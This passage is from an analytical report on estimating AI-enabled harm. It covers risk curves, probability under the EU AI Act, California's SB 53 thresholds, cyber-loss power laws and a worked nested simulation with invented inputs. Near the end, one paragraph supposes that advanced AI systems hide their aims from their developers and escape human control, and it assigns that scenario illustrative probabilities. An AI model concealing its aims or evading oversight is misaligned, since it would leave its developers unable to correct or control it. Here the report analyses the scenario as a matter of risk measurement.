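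They also found problems with each source of data. Benchmarks measure whether an AI system has an ability, but not how often criminals will use it. Incident records seldom show what part AI played. Experts need both kinds of data to give informed judgments. Comparing against a world without AI will also become harder, because attackers are adopting AI in ways outsiders cannot see.

Most current models assume that their factors are independent, which Jackson and colleagues considered rarely justified. Five factors form ten pairs that could be linked, and ten factors form 45. Links between factors can change the mean substantially. Suppose there are either 10 or 40 criminal groups, and attempts succeed either 2 or 8 percent of the time, with both values equally likely in each case. If every group tries once and the two factors are independent, the average number of successes is 25 × 0.05 =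 1.25. If the higher success rate attracts the extra groups, the average is (10 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.08) ÷ 2 = 1.7. The methods paper states that it did not model this link between success and the number of attackers.

### Probability under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) examined whether this risk can be calculated. They found no official method for doing so in the Act's impact assessment or the European Commission's later guidelines, although the Act leaves companies to assess many of their own systems.

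Each term in the definition allows choices that change the answer. Probability depends on how the event is defined. If a chatbot harms a user in one conversation in a million and holds 50 million conversations a year, its developer can truthfully report either a 0.000001 probability of harm per conversation or a near certainty of harming somebody this year. Reporting a frequency of 50 harms a year avoids this ambiguity.

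Companies can also choose how to treat state-of-knowledge uncertainty, by reporting an upper or lower quantile of the probability. Gasiola and colleagues warned of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation gives the lowest figure. A company that counts only observed harms could collect little data, observe none, and report a risk of zero. Using the Jeffreys prior would largely remove the incentive to collect little data. If no harm is observed, the mean probability of harm is about 0.0005 per conversation after 1,000 conversations and about 0.0000005 after a million, so a company that wants a low estimate has to collect more data.

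Gasiola and colleagues objected to the usual practice of multiplying probability by severity because it can put an extremely severe but improbable harm in the lowest risk class. Kaplan and Garrick had a similar objection to "probability times consequence". Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as considering severity first and probability second, and as weighing both against a system's purpose and the burden of regulation.

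Severity is the hardest term to quantify, because the Act protects fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression, which have no natural unit. Gasiola and colleagues suggested ranking harms from less to more severe. A ranking would be enough to draw a risk curve, which shows how often harms of at least a given severity occur, but not to calculate expected harm. People would still have to agree on the ranking, for example on whether a wrongful arrest is worse than a leak of medical records.

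Gasiola and colleagues recommended requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. Evaluators of AI systems are far from doing this in at least one well-studied field, hiring. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of AI hiring tools and found that only one of the 21 common fairness measures could express uncertainty as a probability. Researchers reported 75 percent of the results without any estimate of how much they might vary.

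### Whether any rule sets a number

To test a family of risk curves, a regulator needs a level of harm and a maximum frequency for it. American aviation rules set both, according to Murray and colleagues. Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

Jackson and colleagues described nothing comparable in their account of the rules for AI in 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. In developers' own safety frameworks, a dangerous capability triggers safeguards. Jackson and colleagues described the existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, such as "meaningful uplift" for help in making biological weapons. They did not name any exceptions.

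California's Senate Bill 53 comes closest to setting a limit that risk curves could be compared with. It requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that could plausibly contribute to events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An analyst with a family of curves could read off the distribution of frequencies at either level of harm. But "could plausibly" does not set a maximum frequency, so the analyst would have nothing to compare that distribution with.

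The cyber study cannot answer even the first half of the California question. A yearly loss of $1.75 billion made up of more than 2,000 ransomware attacks at $0.8 million each contains no billion-dollar event, unless a common cause links the attacks. The study's distributions could be compared with a limit on expected annual loss, if someone set one. If the limit for the ransomware scenario were $500 million, the most likely value would be well below it and the 95th percentile above it, so the regulator would also have to specify which statistic to use, as with reactors. Touzet and colleagues proposed that regulators compare developers' models with tolerance levels fixed in advance, and deliberately left the choice of those levels to policymakers.

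### The case against the numbers, and the reply

Much of the evidence against relying on these figures comes from the cyber study itself. No data link benchmark scores to the number or success of real crimes, so the link rests entirely on judgment. One expert ignored the baseline and gave a value a third as large. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one might expect of people who know that others disagree. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, which suggests that some took little account of the disagreement. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

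The analysts published their numerical estimates anyway, arguing that experts can find exactly where they disagree about a number, which is much harder with a word like "significant". The methods paper adds that later data can show a number to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but consistent yearly records show no change, the analysts know they have to revise the model.

The first reply is convincing, and the methods paper reports a small test of it. The team changed three of the 12 probabilities in one baseline model, including one from 50 to 85 percent and another from 90 to 25 percent. They wrote false reasons to match and sent the model to a reviewer. He objected to all three values, but he had been told that some might be false, and he said only that one of them felt "a little high". The test suggests that reviewers can catch large individual errors, but it provides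 little evidence about whether they would catch errors that most experts share.

The second reply is weaker for the current models. A predicted range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion is compatible with almost any record of yearly losses. The records are also poor. The study's sources for the average ransom payment differ by a factor of about four, and one reported that the average had halved in a year. Comparing the yearly results of a single survey could detect a tenfold rise but probably not a doubling, and the most likely values for the two levels of AI differ by roughly a factor of two.

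A narrower range would make the predictions easier to test, but Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty to the total. Even perfect information about the number of criminal groups would leave much of the range in place.

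## Building a family of risk curves for AI-enabled harm

Murray and colleagues estimated average yearly losses and, in their methods paper, suggested two-level simulation for producing full risk curves. The small example below applies that method to financial losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks on companies in one imaginary country. All of its inputs are invented.

### The harm, the year and the incident

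The analyst first measures harm as the money that victims lose in one calendar year, in 2026 dollars. This includes ransoms, stolen funds, repairs and lost sales, but not the distress of people whose records leak. In the as-planned scenario, no AI-assisted attack on the country's companies costs more than $1 million during the year. Each departure from that scenario is an incident, which includes all the losses from one attack, however many companies it reaches.

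Two inputs describe the incidents. The rate λ is the number of incidents above $1 million per year, and the analyst thinks 10 and 40 are equally likely. The exponent α describes how quickly larger incidents become rarer. The share of incidents that exceed x million dollars is x^(−α), where α is 1.5 with probability 0.7 and 1.1 with probability 0.3. If α is 1.5, about one incident in 32 exceeds $10 million and one in 1,000 exceeds $100 million. If α is 1.1, the shares are one in 13 and one in 158. The exceedance frequency is

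Φ(x) = λ × x^(−α) per year.

The analyst treats the two inputs as independent, so there are four possible curves.

### Drawing the unknowns, then the years

A nested simulation has an outer loop for uncertainty about the parameters and an inner loop for chance. The outer loop draws an incident rate and a loss exponent, say 40 a year and 1.1. The inner loop keeps those values fixed and simulates many years. For each year, it draws a number of incidents, which varies around 40, and then a loss for each incident. To get a loss, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates u^(−1/1.1) million dollars. A u of 0.5 gives a loss of $1.9 million, a u of 0.01 gives $66 million, and any u below 0.0005 gives more than $1 billion.

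After 100,000 simulated years, the computer counts the incidents above each size and divides each count by 100,000, which gives one risk curve. It then returns to the outer loop and draws a new rate and exponent for the next curve.

The inner loop has to simulate many years. If the rate is 10 and the exponent 1.5, an incident above $1 billion happens about once in 3,200 years, so a 1,000-year run has a 73 percent chance of containing no such incident.

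This example can be calculated without a simulation, which is more useful for yearly totals. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) uses the insurers' term "aggregate exceedance probability" for the chance that total losses in a period exceed a given amount. A year with one $700 million incident and $400 million in losses from others has a total above $1 billion, but no single incident that large. The analyst has to say whether a plot shows total losses or single incidents. The curves here are for single incidents.

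### The four curves

| Rate and exponent | Probability | Over $10 million, per year | Over $100 million | Over $1 billion | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.010 | 0.0003 | $30 million |
| 40 and 1.5 | 0.35 | 1.26 | 0.040 | 0.0013 | $120 million |
| 10 and 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.063 | 0.0050 | $110 million |
| 40 and 1.1 | 0.15 | 3.18 | 0.252 | 0.0200 | $440 million |
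| Mean curve | | 1.15 | 0.065 | 0.0043 | $135 million |

At $1 billion the median frequency is about 0.0013 a year, or once in 800 years. The mean is about 0.0043, or once in 230 years. The heavier tail, with exponent 1.1, accounts for 87 percent of that mean, although the analyst gives it a probability of only 0.3.

The 87 percent is also what the probability of the heavier tail would become under Bayes' theorem, up from 0.3, if an incident above $1 billion happened soon after the analyst drew the curves. The mean frequency of another such incident would then rise from 0.0043 to about 0.015 a year.

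The analyst would learn the rate from ordinary incidents much faster than the exponent. One year's count would nearly always distinguish a rate of 10 incidents a year from a rate of 40. But even a year with 40 incidents would typically favor the correct exponent by only five or ten to one. Reaching odds of 100 to one would take about 100 incidents, or ten years of records at the lower rate.

### Two states with nearly the same expected loss

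The expected annual loss is $120 million with a rate of 40 and an exponent of 1.5, and $110 million with a rate of 10 and an exponent of 1.1. The two states would nearly overlap on a plot of expected losses like the one in the cyber study, but incidents above $1 billion are about four times as frequent in the second state.

The two curves cross where 40 × x^(−1.5) equals 10 × x^(−1.1), which is at $32 million. Incidents above that size happen about once every four and a half years in both states. Incidents exceed smaller thresholds more often in the state with 40 incidents, so a company that insures small firms should worry more about that state. A government planning for a national emergency should worry more about the state with 10, where very large incidents are more frequent.

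The expected loss of $110 million depends heavily on very rare incidents. Half of it comes from incidents above $1 billion, which happen once in 200 years in that state, and a quarter comes from incidents above $1 trillion, which happen about once in 400,000 years. A power law has no upper limit, so the analyst should add one. If no incident can cost more than $1 trillion, the expected loss falls to $85 million, while the frequency of incidents above $1 billion stays the same. The limit hardly changes the expected loss in the other state, where the exponent is 1.5.

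### Which inputs the records can supply

Researchers already fit models with this structure to real losses. For example, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) combines a random number of extreme incidents with a heavy-tailed distribution of damage.

For the rate, the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) counted about 3,000 publicly reported security incidents a quarter in 2024, up from about 450 in 2008. It estimated that a typical firm's chance of an incident in the next year rose from 2.5 to 9.3 percent over the same period. For losses between 2015 and 2024, it found a median of $603,000, a mean of $14 million and a 95th percentile of $32 million.

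A log-normal distribution with that median and 95th percentile would put about 42 percent of incidents above $1 million, and about one in eight of those would exceed $32 million. In the invented example, one in 45 or one in 181 of the incidents above $1 million exceeds $32 million. The invented tails are therefore thinner, although public records probably overrepresent large losses.

Several studies have estimated the exponent directly. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people whose identities were exposed in each breach. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that had each hit at least two organizations. The exponent for the number of victims per event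 was 0.74.

Japanese data provide a rough check. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), companies reported 830 breaches to the country's privacy regulator in the first 16 days of October 2026. Of these, 22 affected at least a million people, including four that affected more than 10 million. The drop from 22 to 4 again gives an exponent of 0.74. The exact match is luck, because with so few cases the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3.

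| Data | Unit | Exponent | How much rarer an event ten times larger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | People per breach | 0.7 | 5 times |
| Henderson and colleagues | Organizations per event | 0.74 | 5.5 times |
| *Double Trouble* | People per breach | 0.74 | 5.5 times |
| Invented, heavier tail | Dollars per incident | 1.1 | 13 times |
| Invented, thinner tail | Dollars per incident | 1.5 | 32 times |

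The real data are counts of victims, and financial losses may not grow in proportion. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per record falls as breaches get larger. If a breach affecting ten times as many people costs only five times as much, an exponent of 0.74 for people becomes about 1.06 for dollars, close to the exponent of the heavier invented tail. However, *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports exponents below 1 for money lost between 2008 and 2020 across business sectors. With such an exponent, the expected loss is infinite unless the analyst sets an upper limit, and its value then depends largely on that limit.

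If the analyst gave an exponent of 0.74 a probability of 0.1 and scaled the other two probabilities down to sum to 0.9, the frequency of incidents above $1 billion on the mean curve would rise from 0.0043 to about 0.019 a year.

Henderson and colleagues extended their fitted curve to events 100 times larger than the 2023 breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit, the largest in their data. They estimated that such an event would cost about $200 billion and happen on average once in 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. The 206 is an average of the waiting times from 10,000 fits, which makes the event look rarer than averaging the frequencies would. The probability of an event next year depends on the mean frequency. In the invented example, the mean frequency of an incident above $1 billion is once in 230 years, but the average waiting time is about 1,420 years. The shape of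 the tail is also uncertain, since a log-normal distribution, which would make the largest events rarer, fitted their data about as well as a power law.

The least certain input is the share of incidents that involve AI. IBM (2026) estimated that attackers used AI in about one in four malicious breaches, based on a study of 602 breached organizations (Cybersecurity Dive). The FBI first counted AI-related complaints in the 2025 edition of its annual report on online crime, which recorded more than 22,000 of them and nearly $893 million in losses (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026). Those losses were under 5 percent of all reported losses and averaged about $40,000 per complaint. Most of the money, $632 million, was lost to investment scams (iTnews, *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*), so the figures are weak evidence about million-dollar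 attacks on companies.

An analyst today could therefore estimate the overall rate and a plausible range for the exponent, but would have to rely mostly on judgment for the share due to AI.

### Rates that change within weeks

Japanese companies reported 1,264 breaches from April through September 2026, or about 7 a day. At that rate, there would have been about 110 reports in the first 16 days of October, but there were 830. September's rate was higher, with 303 reports according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), but it would still have given only about 160. Companies have to report within days of discovering a breach, so some of the October reports may concern earlier attacks. But other counts rose too. The Express Tribune's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* (2026) reported that the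 insurance broker Marsh received 105 incident reports from clients in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026) described a sharp jump in claims at Japan's biggest property insurers.

When rates change this fast, months are not exchangeable, so pooling them gives wrong estimates. One fix is to forecast only the next quarter and update the rate and the tail separately. Maillart and Sornette found that the tail exponent stayed stable while the total number of exposed identities grew quickly, so old data may still be useful for the tail. But tails can also change. The Cyentia Institute found that the 90th percentile loss from system intrusions fell from $221 million to $7.4 million between 2008 and 2024, while for ransomware it rose from $5 million to $28 million.

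The analyst can also include sudden jumps in the outer loop. If the rate has a one in five chance of rising fivefold next quarter and otherwise stays the same, its mean is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times the present rate. A fivefold jump from September's rate would have given about 810 reports in 16 days, close to the actual number, though it is easy to choose the right factor after the event.

A surge may also make each incident more expensive. Satter (2026), in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, reported that security firms had run out of capacity to help victims. A company that waits longer for help will probably lose more, which would link the rate to the tail. If the heavier invented tail can occur only with the higher rate, and each value keeps its overall probability, the mean frequency of incidents above $1 billion rises from 0.0043 to 0.0064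 a year.

### Attackers who adapt

Like terrorists, criminals respond to new defenses. Jackson and colleagues noted that the usual cyber risk frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and cannot represent rapid changes in what attackers can do.

Suppose that attackers make 400 attempts a year and succeed in 10 percent of them, which gives 40 incidents. A new filter halves the success rate. An analyst who assumes that the number of attempts stays the same will predict 20 incidents. But if attackers use AI to make 700 attempts, there will be 35 incidents, a drop of 5 instead of 20.

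The solution is to draw a separate family of curves for each defense under consideration, and to ask experts how many attempts they expect once attackers know about that defense. The outer loop then samples the number of attempts and the success rate together. Each frequency now depends on a stated policy, so the curves no longer apply if the policy changes. Experts will still struggle to predict a technique that no attacker has tried, and methods can shift a lot. In Cyentia's data, the share of incidents that began with an attack on a public-facing application rose from single digits to a peak of 38 percent between 2016 and 2024.

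### One flaw that hits many victims

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same program, and an attack through it would cost each of them $2 million. If each company has an independent 1 percent chance of an attack each year, together they suffer an average of 10 attacks and $20 million in losses a year. A year with losses above $1 billion is practically impossible. If instead a single flaw leads to attacks on all 1,000 companies once in a century, the average is still 10 attacks and $20 million a year, but the companies lose $2 billion at once.

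This is the common-cause failure of reactor studies, and the invented example handles it by defining an incident as everything that follows from one attack. Real records seldom group incidents this way. Japanese companies each file their own reports, so a breach at one cloud provider can appear as many incidents, and *Double Trouble* reports that such cases are becoming more common. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey that found the same trend for services such as email distribution. An analyst who treats every report as separate will overestimate the rate of incidents and underestimate the tail.

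Henderson and colleagues show that insurance claims can be regrouped by event. They had a language model label each claim as isolated or as part of a wider event. This connected more than 5,000 claims to about 150 events. When they checked 300 of the connected claims by hand, they found four mistakes.

For attacks with no precedent, researchers often use stress tests. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) considers a cloud failure that hits nearly all of an insurer's customers, but does not estimate its probability in advance. The analyst can add such a scenario to the family of risk curves only by giving it a frequency, however uncertain.

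### Which incidents to compare with

The frequency of a large loss depends heavily on which companies the analyst includes. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that 0.7 percent of insurance claims from companies with revenue below $2 billion reached $5 million, compared with 24 percent of claims from larger companies. An insurer whose claims came equally from both groups would see about 12 percent reach $5 million. If its analysts used the figure for smaller companies, they would underestimate that share by a factor of about 16.

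A risk curve also depends on which years and causes it covers. Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026) estimates the economic losses from 24 past cyber catastrophes, with a cutoff of $800 million. The list excludes attacks on single companies, according to The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*. Henderson and colleagues noted that nine events since 1998 had cost at least ten times as much as the MOVEit breach, or one every three years. Their own curve, based on claims from 2020 to 2024, gives a rate of one every 28 years. They also noted that 82 percent of the losses on the list date from 1998 to 2004. The list includes the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which came from a faulty software update, not an attacker.

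If the classes are different kinds of company, the analyst can draw a curve for each kind and add the frequencies, as with separate scenarios in an event tree. If nobody knows which class is right, such as whether 2001 or 2024 is the better guide to 2027, the choice belongs in the outer loop, with a probability for each option. The AI share can go there too. An analyst might give equal probability to AI shares of 5 and 25 percent of all incidents, which alone would spread the curves by a factor of five.

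### Late and missing reports

Counts of recent incidents are usually too low. The Cyentia Institute's records showed a fall in the last quarter of 2024, but its researchers found more than 3,500 incidents for that quarter in a service that monitors news of attacks, and concluded that the fall was due to delayed reporting. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) notes that recent insurance claims are more likely to still be open, with their final cost unknown. Some losses are never recorded. The FBI's total for ransomware losses in 2025 is a little over $32 million, which is about what Cyentia gives as the 95th-percentile cost of a single incident.

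Missing reports can also distort the tail. Suppose that 1,000 incidents exceed $1 million and the true exponent is 1.5, so 32 of them exceed $10 million. If every incident above $10 million becomes public but only a quarter of the smaller ones do, the record contains 274 incidents, and nearly 12 percent of them exceed $10 million. An analyst would calculate an exponent of about 0.94 instead of 1.5. This effect could partly explain some of the very heavy tails in published studies.

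One repair is to fit the tail only to incidents too large for companies to conceal easily. The analyst can then estimate the number of smaller incidents by comparing two independent lists. If the lists have 3,000 and 3,500 incidents, and 2,000 appear on both, the estimated total is 3,000 × 3,500 ÷ 2,000 = 5,250. The estimate will be too low if the same famous incidents tend to appear on both lists, which is likely. The analyst should therefore put a distribution on the share of incidents that go unreported and sample from it in the outer loop.

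### Harms without a meaningful frequency

These repairs all assume that the harm happens repeatedly. This is true of ransomware, invoice fraud, harmful advice from chatbots and wrongful rejections by hiring software. It is roughly true of attacks on power grids, which are rare but have many possible targets.

Frequencies are harder to interpret for AI-assisted biological attacks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. Attackers had little help from AI in those years, so the bound is more useful for estimating the baseline than the risk in the years ahead. Murray and colleagues also do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labor market disruption, where there are no separate incidents to count.

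The frequency layer has no clear meaning for a single unprecedented catastrophe, such as AI systems permanently escaping human control. The imagined copies would be whole worlds, with their AI systems, companies and laws, and as with the uninspected weld, the width of the family would depend on what the copies had in common. A frequency of 0.05 a year would also imply an average of 2.5 such catastrophes in 50 years, although this kind could happen only once.

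A plain probability over a stated period, as in Kaplan and Garrick's first-level definition, is clearer. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI systems will learn to hide their aims from their developers. If they do, the analyst puts the probability of losing control by 2040 at 10 percent, and otherwise at 0.5 percent. The overall probability is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 2.4 percent. Also reporting the two conditional probabilities, as Mosleh and Bier suggested, shows how much research on hidden aims could change the estimate.

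The analyst can still put both kinds of harm in one assessment, because a small mean frequency is nearly equal to the probability of an event next year. On the invented mean curve, incidents above $1 trillion have a frequency of about two in a million per year. If the analyst gives an unprecedented AI catastrophe of that size a probability of one in 10,000 next year, that is about 50 times the probability from the curve. For losses that large, the analyst should show the catastrophe's probability separately and give the reasons for it, since records of past cyberattacks cannot confirm or correct it.
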